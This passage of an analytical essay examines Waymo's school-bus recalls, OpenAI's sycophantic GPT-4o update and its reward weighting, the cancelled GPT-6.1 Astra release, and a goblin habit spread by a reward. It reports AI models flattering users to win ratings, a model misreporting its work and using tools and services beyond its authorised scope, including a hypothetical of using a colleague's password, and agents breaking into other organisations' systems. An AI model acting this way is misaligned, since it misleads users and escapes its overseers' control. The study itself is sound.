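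The violations after 17 November are even harder to attribute to the recalled fault. On 1 December a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Others followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought Austin's count to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Two more occurred on 14 January and 25 March. Atlanta's count had risen from six to nine by the end of January.

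In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three violations still followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", so its engineers were probably examining both how well the cars recognised the signals and how they ranked the rules.

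### A wrong answer from Michigan

The clearest evidence of a second cause comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. The NTSB began investigating the Austin incidents in January 2026. Its preliminary account of the 12 January violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

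On a clear, dry morning, a school bus had stopped on a four-lane road with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. After three other vehicles had passed the bus, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance. A fourth vehicle went by. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

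The car stopped and then drove on too soon because a human assistant had wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. To a bystander, this would have looked just like the fault in the recall report. The developers were relying on the domain assumption that an assistant would answer such a question correctly, which was false that morning. The hotfix could not have helped, because it keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals, and the car had just been told there were none.

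The car had stopped correctly, but its software requested help identifying flashing lights and extended arms even in good light, which also suggests a weakness in recognition. Waymo could improve the recognition, or it could require a second opinion before a car passes any bus that appears to have its stop arm out. Retraining the assistants might also help, though the NTSB has not explained why this one answered "No".

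On 3 December, before this happened, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what role remote assistants played around school buses and how they or the software decided that a car could proceed.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the agency added the 25 March violation to the same investigation. CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the agency initially expected the work to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. The cause of one violation seems fairly clear, but the public still doesn't know what happened in most of the others.

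### Judging the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. A recall query investigates whether an earlier recall solved the problem, and it can lead to a new or wider recall. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

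Both statements could be true if the violations continued through the winter and stopped in the spring, perhaps because of later updates. In that case, the remedy that Waymo reported in December 2025 would not have been enough.

"Most" also says less than it seems to. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo completed the hotfix, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Suppose the cars had passed ten buses a month during those two months and three a month during the next twelve. The hotfix would have removed 70% of the violations, yet 36 of the 56 would have come after it. To see whether the cars improved, NHTSA needs a rate:

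violations per encounter = school buses passed illegally ÷ stopped school buses encountered

Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, but it has not published this rate for the releases before and after the hotfix. In December 2025 NHTSA asked for the number of encounters and the exact software version in each incident, which together would allow a comparison of the releases. The agency has kept its total counts confidential, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

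In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district's cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, they would have recorded about nine in the roughly six weeks of school between 17 November and 14 January, but they recorded six. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would still occur by chance about one time in five. Waymo reported "material improvement" in January, which may have been true, but Austin recorded too few violations to confirm it.

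The absence of recorded violations since March is better evidence. Austin has automatic cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and at the old rate they would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. If the cameras still work as before and Waymo still drives when school buses are running, luck is a very poor explanation for their recording none. A smaller problem could remain, however. A fault that caused one violation every ten school weeks on average would have about a one in seven chance of causing none in 20 weeks.

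A car can also commit a violation without being cited. Waymo's first known incident did not lead to a citation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman pointed out that in cities without cameras on the buses, somebody has to see the car and report it.

Even a good rate would not show whether the hotfix had corrected the conflict between the rules, because the same release included other improvements for school buses that could also have reduced violations. Engineers could settle this by replaying the recorded encounters from September and October in a simulator, first with the old ranking and then with only the ranking changed, and counting how often the car drove off. For the later incidents, they would check whether the software had predicted that the bus was about to move. NHTSA also asked Waymo for video of each incident, alongside the car's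 planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users.

If no later incident shows the old pattern, the hotfix worked, but Waymo still had to find out why its cars were passing stopped school buses.

### A recall with no owners to notify

In an ordinary recall, the maker writes to owners and asks them to bring their cars in for repair. Some never do, so defective cars can stay on the road for years. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars and could update their software itself, without having to take any out of service. It finished the update in 12 days and filed the recall report 23 days later.

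The recall made Waymo describe the fault, name the affected software and give a date by which it had corrected every car, but it did not itself repair anything. NHTSA's recall query depends on the correction date. If Waymo had changed the software without a recall, outsiders would have seen cars passing buses in December but would have had no official claim to compare this with.

On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, emailed Waymo for NHTSA's defects office to ask whether there was a fix and whether the company would file a recall for it. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. The board might have done so without the email. An earlier Waymo recall, for cars that hit gates and chains, also came well after the repair. The company had updated the cars by 26 December 2024 and issued the recall in May 2025.

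Frequent updates make recalls of this kind harder to judge. Waymo defined the recalled product as the software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release. By the following spring, the cars were presumably running versions that the recall report did not describe. A later update can bring back an old fault, or correct one that the official remedy missed, without anyone outside the company knowing. Waymo has said it would welcome more discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

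Waymo's cars kept driving during the recall, though the word may suggest otherwise. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop them for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused because it believed the updates had already improved the cars enough. Koopman notes that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. With hindsight, the district had the better case. Its request came on 20 November, too late to prevent the violations during the rollout, but a limit on hours would probably have prevented most of those in the following months, whatever their causes. Waymo could have lifted the limit once it had good evidence that the cars obeyed the law.

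### Freeways, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo did restrict freeway driving in 2026 while it investigated why its cars were entering construction zones. In April and May, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones. Another seven in the San Francisco area entered freeway lanes under construction. One passenger said his car sped up among construction signs while police followed it. In June, Waymo recalled almost 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

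Waymo said in the recall notice that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility is another ranking error, in which a reasonable rule about hazards overrides the duty to stay out of a closed area. Correcting the ranking for school buses had not corrected this one, because the two cases involve different rules. Developers who find one such conflict have good reason to search for others, but the number of pairs to check grows quickly, reaching 4,950 with 100 rules.

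The cars later returned to freeways, and some entered construction zones again. In November 2026, California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covered cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The next day the company was still working on the repair, so the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

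A limit like this works quickly, but a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so a month without incidents is not evidence that the software has improved. Waymo will have to test the repair in simulation or on closed roads, then watch closely when the cars return. After the spring restriction ended, the problem reappeared in the autumn.

Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo completed an update to fix the problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A year earlier, Austin's police had been raising a related concern with the company after they saw cars ignore officers' directions when the traffic light was green. It is unclear whether the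 update corrects both mistakes, which differ because the car in the collision obeyed the officer at first and the cars in the earlier reports apparently did not.

Waymo also issued a recall over flooded roads in 2026. None of these later recalls had the same trigger as the school bus fault, but each involved software shared across a large fleet, so some car was likely to encounter even a rare situation before long.

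### What the crash record leaves open

Waymo has often answered questions about school buses by pointing to its crash record. By its own figures from late 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody has reported a collision in any of the school bus incidents.

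(A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but apparently no school bus was involved. The child ran out from behind a parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Both federal agencies are investigating.)

This record is a strong argument for having driverless taxis at all. A reader of Koopman's post argued that if the cars prevent many injuries, a city might reasonably accept some that occasionally break a traffic law. But the average is weak evidence of whether Waymo has fixed a particular fault, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025 and very little of that was past stopped school buses. The average could improve even if the cars got much worse around buses, as long as they got slightly better at ordinary junctions.

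The average also covers many versions of the software. Koopman points out that if the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, the millions of earlier miles were driven by different software and gave no warning of it. In the recall report, Waymo largely confirms this for the conflict between the rules, saying the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses would be more relevant, but published claims disagree about which do better. Waymo is confident that its cars do, while Koopman's rough calculation suggests that they do perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers do often pass stopped buses illegally. A national association of school transport directors estimates 42 million illegal passes a year, and Austin issued more than 7,000 citations in the school year in which Waymo's cars received 24. These totals do not show who is safer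 because they do not account for how many buses each group encountered.

Austin's police also compared Waymo with human drivers who had received a citation, about 98% of whom did not receive a second one that semester. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. Still, Waymo can use one citation to correct the software in all its cars, although this advantage is much smaller if it corrects the wrong cause.

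The lack of collisions is also weak evidence. Suppose a car that illegally passes a school bus has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. At Austin's autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, the average wait for the first collision would be about 670 school weeks, or 18 years.

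## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Waymo's engineers resolved a conflict between two rules by ranking them. In April 2025, OpenAI had a conflict between a written rule and a score it used to train ChatGPT. The rule was that the model should not flatter people, but the score came from users' ratings, and a model could raise it by flattering them.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People complained almost at once. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we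 missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often with overly flattering or agreeable answers.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a change in the default model's manner reached many of them within a day or two.

### How OpenAI combined the scores

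To produce an update, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, and the weights affect the model's behaviour as much as the signals do.

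The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the model has two possible answers about the cereal cafe. The candid one explains that few people would pay for soggy cereal, and the flattering one praises the owner's originality. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. The user signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

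candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.375. At a weight of 0.3 the candid answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62, and at 0.4 it trails by 0.64 to 0.66. The candid answer's lead on the main signal is unchanged. Even an overall lead of 0.02 for the flattering answer matters, because training repeats the comparison over a huge number of answers and keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

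In general, the flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds a / (a + b), where a is the candid answer's lead on the main signal and b is the flattering answer's lead on the user signal. So a change that reduces a can cause flattery even if the weights stay the same. This matters because the update also included changes to memory and newer training data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem.

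Suppose OpenAI sets w at 0.3, which is safe in the example. Suppose also that one of the other changes makes the main signal slightly worse at distinguishing the two answers, so that it now gives the candid answer 0.7. Without the user signal, that change would be harmless too, because the flattering answer gets only 0.5. An engineer who tested each change separately would therefore have approved both. With both changes, however, the threshold falls to about 0.29, and the flattering answer scores 0.62 to the candid answer's 0.61.

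The postmortem doesn't give the actual weights, and it reports no test in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away. The evidence for this explanation is therefore mostly the company's own judgement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, also heard that several teams had examined the update and concluded that it gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

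### Why a thumbs-up is a poor measure

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine learning researcher Lambert (2025) argued that the thumbs signal was probably too easy to exploit. Praising a business plan is easier than judging it well. Lambert says that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always pursue the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since in the example above it depends on the weights, but a signal that the model can easily raise does need a low weight or a good check.

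People press thumbs-down when an answer annoys them, but it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the Model Spec stress test by Zhang and colleagues, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer. For example, someone who has just described their own cafe is a poor judge of an answer about it, and a stranger would probably rate the candid answer higher.

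The timing of feedback makes the problem worse, because the would-be owner presses the button within seconds but may not find out for a year whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In requirements engineering terms, OpenAI relied on the domain assumption that people like the answers that serve them well. That assumption is true often enough to be useful, but it is false in just the cases where flattery earns better ratings.

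OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Another possible repair is to stop adding the scores together. In a weighted sum, enough popularity can make up for any loss of candour. If OpenAI instead threw out every answer that scored below 0.6 on the main signal, the flattering answer in the example would lose whatever the weight on users' ratings. The drawback is that the main signal makes mistakes too, and a hard limit would discard some good answers along with the flattering ones. (Reward signals can also teach a model less obvious things than flattery, and one later spread a verbal habit between OpenAI's models.)

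### What the release checks measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before it released an update like this one.

Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

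The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A user who wants to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant is not malicious, and praising the plan is not dangerous in itself. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

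In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their behaviour with that of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. But training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so the test mostly confirmed that it earned them. The reward and the test relied on the same assumption about users, so a mistake in that assumption would make both wrong in the same direction.

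Expert testing was the only check that turned up signs of a problem. OpenAI's experienced model designers talk to each new version before release, in what they call "vibe checks". According to the postmortem, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had listed sycophancy as something to test for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. They write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and started a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. The journalists relied on anonymous employees, but the company had more reason to describe the warning as vague.

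### The decision to launch

The update had scored well in evaluations and test users liked it, but some experts were uneasy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and said a week later that this decision was "the wrong call".

The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Lambert points out that slightly strange models are common and that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with them. If every uneasy feeling stopped an update, OpenAI would release very few. Researchers also learn over their careers to trust measurements over hunches, and perhaps a hundred or more measurements favored the update.

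OpenAI's testers could still have written 50 questions like the one about the cereal cafe, put them to the old and new versions, and had people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote which. That might have taken a day or two, and it would have given the company a number to compare with its other results, rather than just a feeling. The update doesn't seem to have been urgent enough to rule this out.

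Some well-respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed the change only because users objected. Lambert disagrees. In his conversations with people who train models' behaviour at several companies, keeping users coming back was not even "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team.

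These accounts are compatible, because different people train a model and choose which version to release. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users then favoured the version that employees called HH. Users' approval therefore affected the result during both training and selection. If some candidates flatter a little more than others and users return to those more often, a company that picks the most popular candidate will pick a flattering one, even if nobody intends to.

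### A new prompt, then an old model

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly because a system prompt is only text. The change left the model's parameters as training had set them, so it reduced the flattery without removing its cause.

On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. It could perhaps have gone faster, but OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Most users therefore had the flattering version for three or four days.

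The rollback removed the April update, HH, but the version it restored, which employees called GG, also flattered people. OpenAI had released GG in late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company announced that users again had a version with "more balanced" behaviour, but it was more balanced only in comparison with HH.

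OpenAI didn't replace the default model with a clearly less validating one until it released GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that flattery caused the crises. The April update cannot explain most of them, because it was in use for only a few days and the conversations took place throughout the spring and summer. If flattery contributed, much of it must have come from versions that OpenAI regarded as acceptable.

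GPT-5 did better in tests by outside groups, including psychiatrists at Stanford, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities. This helps with differences of taste, but someone who chooses "friendly" may still need to hear that a business idea, such as selling soggy cereal, won't work.

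### Whether the written rules were enough

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI did not need to add a rule. The mistake was in the reward and the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that stating its goals in the Model Spec was not enough without strong evaluations to back them up. Outsiders could still use the document to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, which is why Lambert argues that every leading laboratory should publish one.

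However, a written specification may have gaps. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested OpenAI's models against the 11 April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which dates from two weeks before the flattering update, and found that the models broke the spec more often where they disagreed with one another.

To find difficult requests, the team started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. For each of 150,000 random pairs, they had three language models write a request that put the two values in conflict. They then added versions in which the user strongly favours one value. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" save 50% on computing costs.

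Zhang and colleagues scored twelve models' answers on each value from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote the scale for each value. The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores and counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests caused substantial disagreement across most of the models.

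The test is based on the idea that if the rules are clear and consistent, five very different answers to a request should include at least one that the rules allow. If all five break the rules, perhaps every possible answer would. The five OpenAI models all failed together on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

These figures depend heavily on the grading. An answer failed if at least two of the three language-model graders found it non-compliant or ambiguous. If one objection were enough, the 9.7% would become 49.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the answers it graded, while o3 objected to 35.5%. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary conversation. The increase from 0.7% to 9.7% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the same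 graders applied the same rules to both.

A specification can have gaps even where it doesn't contradict itself. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make guns from household items, but only some suggested other ways of staying safe. The graders found every answer equally compliant. A developer who trained a model only to comply with the specification would have no reason to prefer the more useful answers.

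In an example that resembles the flattery case in reverse, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present views from any part of a range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a tension between the rule about opinions and the rules about factual accuracy. It could also be another case in which the models learned something in training that the Model Spec did not require, since they agreed closely and confusion over ambiguous rules would more naturally produce varied answers.

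The rule against flattery also has unclear edges. A model that writes the cloud paragraph as requested is arguably doing its job, but the board may spend a lot of money because of it. Earlier audits such as SpecEval mostly checked one principle at a time, which should catch plain flattery but would miss a conflict like this. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers look for requests to which their models respond differently and clarify the rules involved. They also point to work by He and colleagues, who borrowed lawyers' methods for interpreting statutes with conflicting provisions. Later versions of the Model Spec may have closed some of these gaps, so the 2025 figures should not be applied to those versions.

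### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The company had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that the model had failed its safety and alignment standards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The model improved in some ways on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out on 3 September. It wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less "lazy", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

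It had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times it used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026).

Suppose a programmer asks such a model to fix a program, but the fix requires a database password that the programmer has not supplied. Some models would give up, but a good one would explain the problem and ask for access. A model with the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra might find a colleague's password in an old file, use it, and then report that it had made a small change to the code. If the program now works, the programmer may happily press thumbs-up.

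Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to find the right balance between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it working when a task gets difficult, as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*. OpenAI had not established a cause when it cancelled the release, but this may be the problem with the reward weights again, with completed tasks in place of happy users. The company planned to investigate, use more reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

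### What could now stop a release

In April 2025, OpenAI's formal rules for stopping a release were mainly about severe harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* from that month, the company would not release a model with a "High" capability for such harm until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. A chatbot that praised bad business plans fell far below these thresholds. An internal group recommended safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject its advice.

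After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

By September 2026 some of these checks came earlier. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it inside the company, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. OpenAI had also written new tests of whether a model stays within the scope a user has authorised. On the day of the cancellation, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it acknowledged that such requirements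 slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The chair of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) noted.

The cancellation is good evidence that a model's behaviour could now stop its release, because GPT-6.1 Astra had improvements that would have counted strongly in its favour in 2025. However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and Florida was suing the company. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI had suspended training of its most powerful models over an incident involving a different model. A company in that position might have cancelled a doubtful model even if its procedures did not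 require it.

The evidence behind the two decisions also differed. In 2025 the measurements favoured a launch and only the testers objected, whereas in 2026 the test results themselves were bad. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its alignment tests. It does not show whether OpenAI will keep the harder part of its promise, which was to hold back a model when the tests look good but experienced people feel that something is wrong.

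Good test results can still mislead, and GPT-6 Astra may be an example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks, without being told to, significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

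Both results may be correct, since the two groups tested different situations. OpenAI had designed its evaluation around an incident it already knew about, and a model can improve greatly in one kind of situation while getting worse in another. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in 2025, but in 2026 it did have a test for overstepping, which GPT-6 Astra passed perfectly.

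## How talk of goblins spread through OpenAI's models

From November 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors, in answers that had nothing to do with them. Users reported phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). The habit did little harm, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows it from a reward in training to answers where the reward had never applied, and then into the next model. OpenAI came closer to tracing this habit to a single reward than it did with ChatGPT's flattery, for which it published no such test.

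### From a complaint about tone to one personality

After GPT-5.1 came out in November, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed, because both words were still rare. No evaluation score had dropped, so nothing pointed to a particular change in training.

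GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins in early 2026, and this time both staff and users noticed. At the time, ChatGPT let people choose a personality. The system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". When engineers compared the personalities, they found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

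Suppose there were 10 million responses with 3,000 mentions among them. (OpenAI has not published the real totals.) The rates would be

Nerdy: 2,000 mentions ÷ 250,000 responses = 0.8%

all others: 1,000 mentions ÷ 9,750,000 responses ≈ 0.01%

The Nerdy rate is about 78 times the other one, and the totals don't affect this ratio.

ChatGPT's personalities are different prompts for the same models, so a habit learned from web text should appear under all of them. This gave a way to check one innocent explanation, that the models mentioned goblins more because people on the internet had started to. If the mentions had been spread evenly, the Nerdy personality would have had about 2.5% of them.

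This argument has a gap, because a playful prompt could bring out a playful word that the model had learned anywhere. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI accepted that the prompt explained part of the pattern. But the prompt could not easily explain why mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so the engineers examined how the models had learned to follow the prompt.

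### The reward for sounding nerdy

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and had used one of them to encourage the Nerdy personality. To look for a signal that favoured mentions of creatures, engineers used Codex to compare answers from the training runs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because goblins are more likely to appear in a bedtime story than in an answer about tax, and stories might score higher for unrelated reasons.

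The Nerdy reward stood out at once. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to answers with creatures. OpenAI has not said how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing the effect. A reward with no real preference would favor creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets about one time in 75. That would be weak evidence if the engineers had checked dozens of rewards and picked the worst, but it is stronger here because they already suspected this one because of the goblins.

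The comparison can't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Answers with goblins are probably more playful in general, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Engineers could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again. If the scores hardly changed, the reward was favouring other features of the answers. Training would have reinforced the word either way, but the distinction matters for prevention, because another reward for playfulness could produce a different verbal habit.

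This was a specification error. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward it wrote also favored talk of goblins, which nobody had asked for. As far as anyone knows, software applied the reward correctly. Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked the answers, but OpenAI's own account mentions only a reward signal.

### How goblins reached ordinary answers

OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without that prompt. To see whether the habit was transferring, engineers tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

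This is consistent with the 78-fold difference. If the Nerdy rate doubles from 0.4% to 0.8% and the ordinary rate doubles from 0.005% to 0.01%, goblins become twice as common in both but remain concentrated in Nerdy answers. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

Whether the habit spreads to other prompts depends on the training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the habit in small open models by training them on answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained each copy under one system prompt, then counted goblins under other prompts. One model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Training under three persona prompts gave averages of 63.8% under the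 training prompt and 0.4% under the others. Even training under just the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt confined the habit almost entirely to that prompt.

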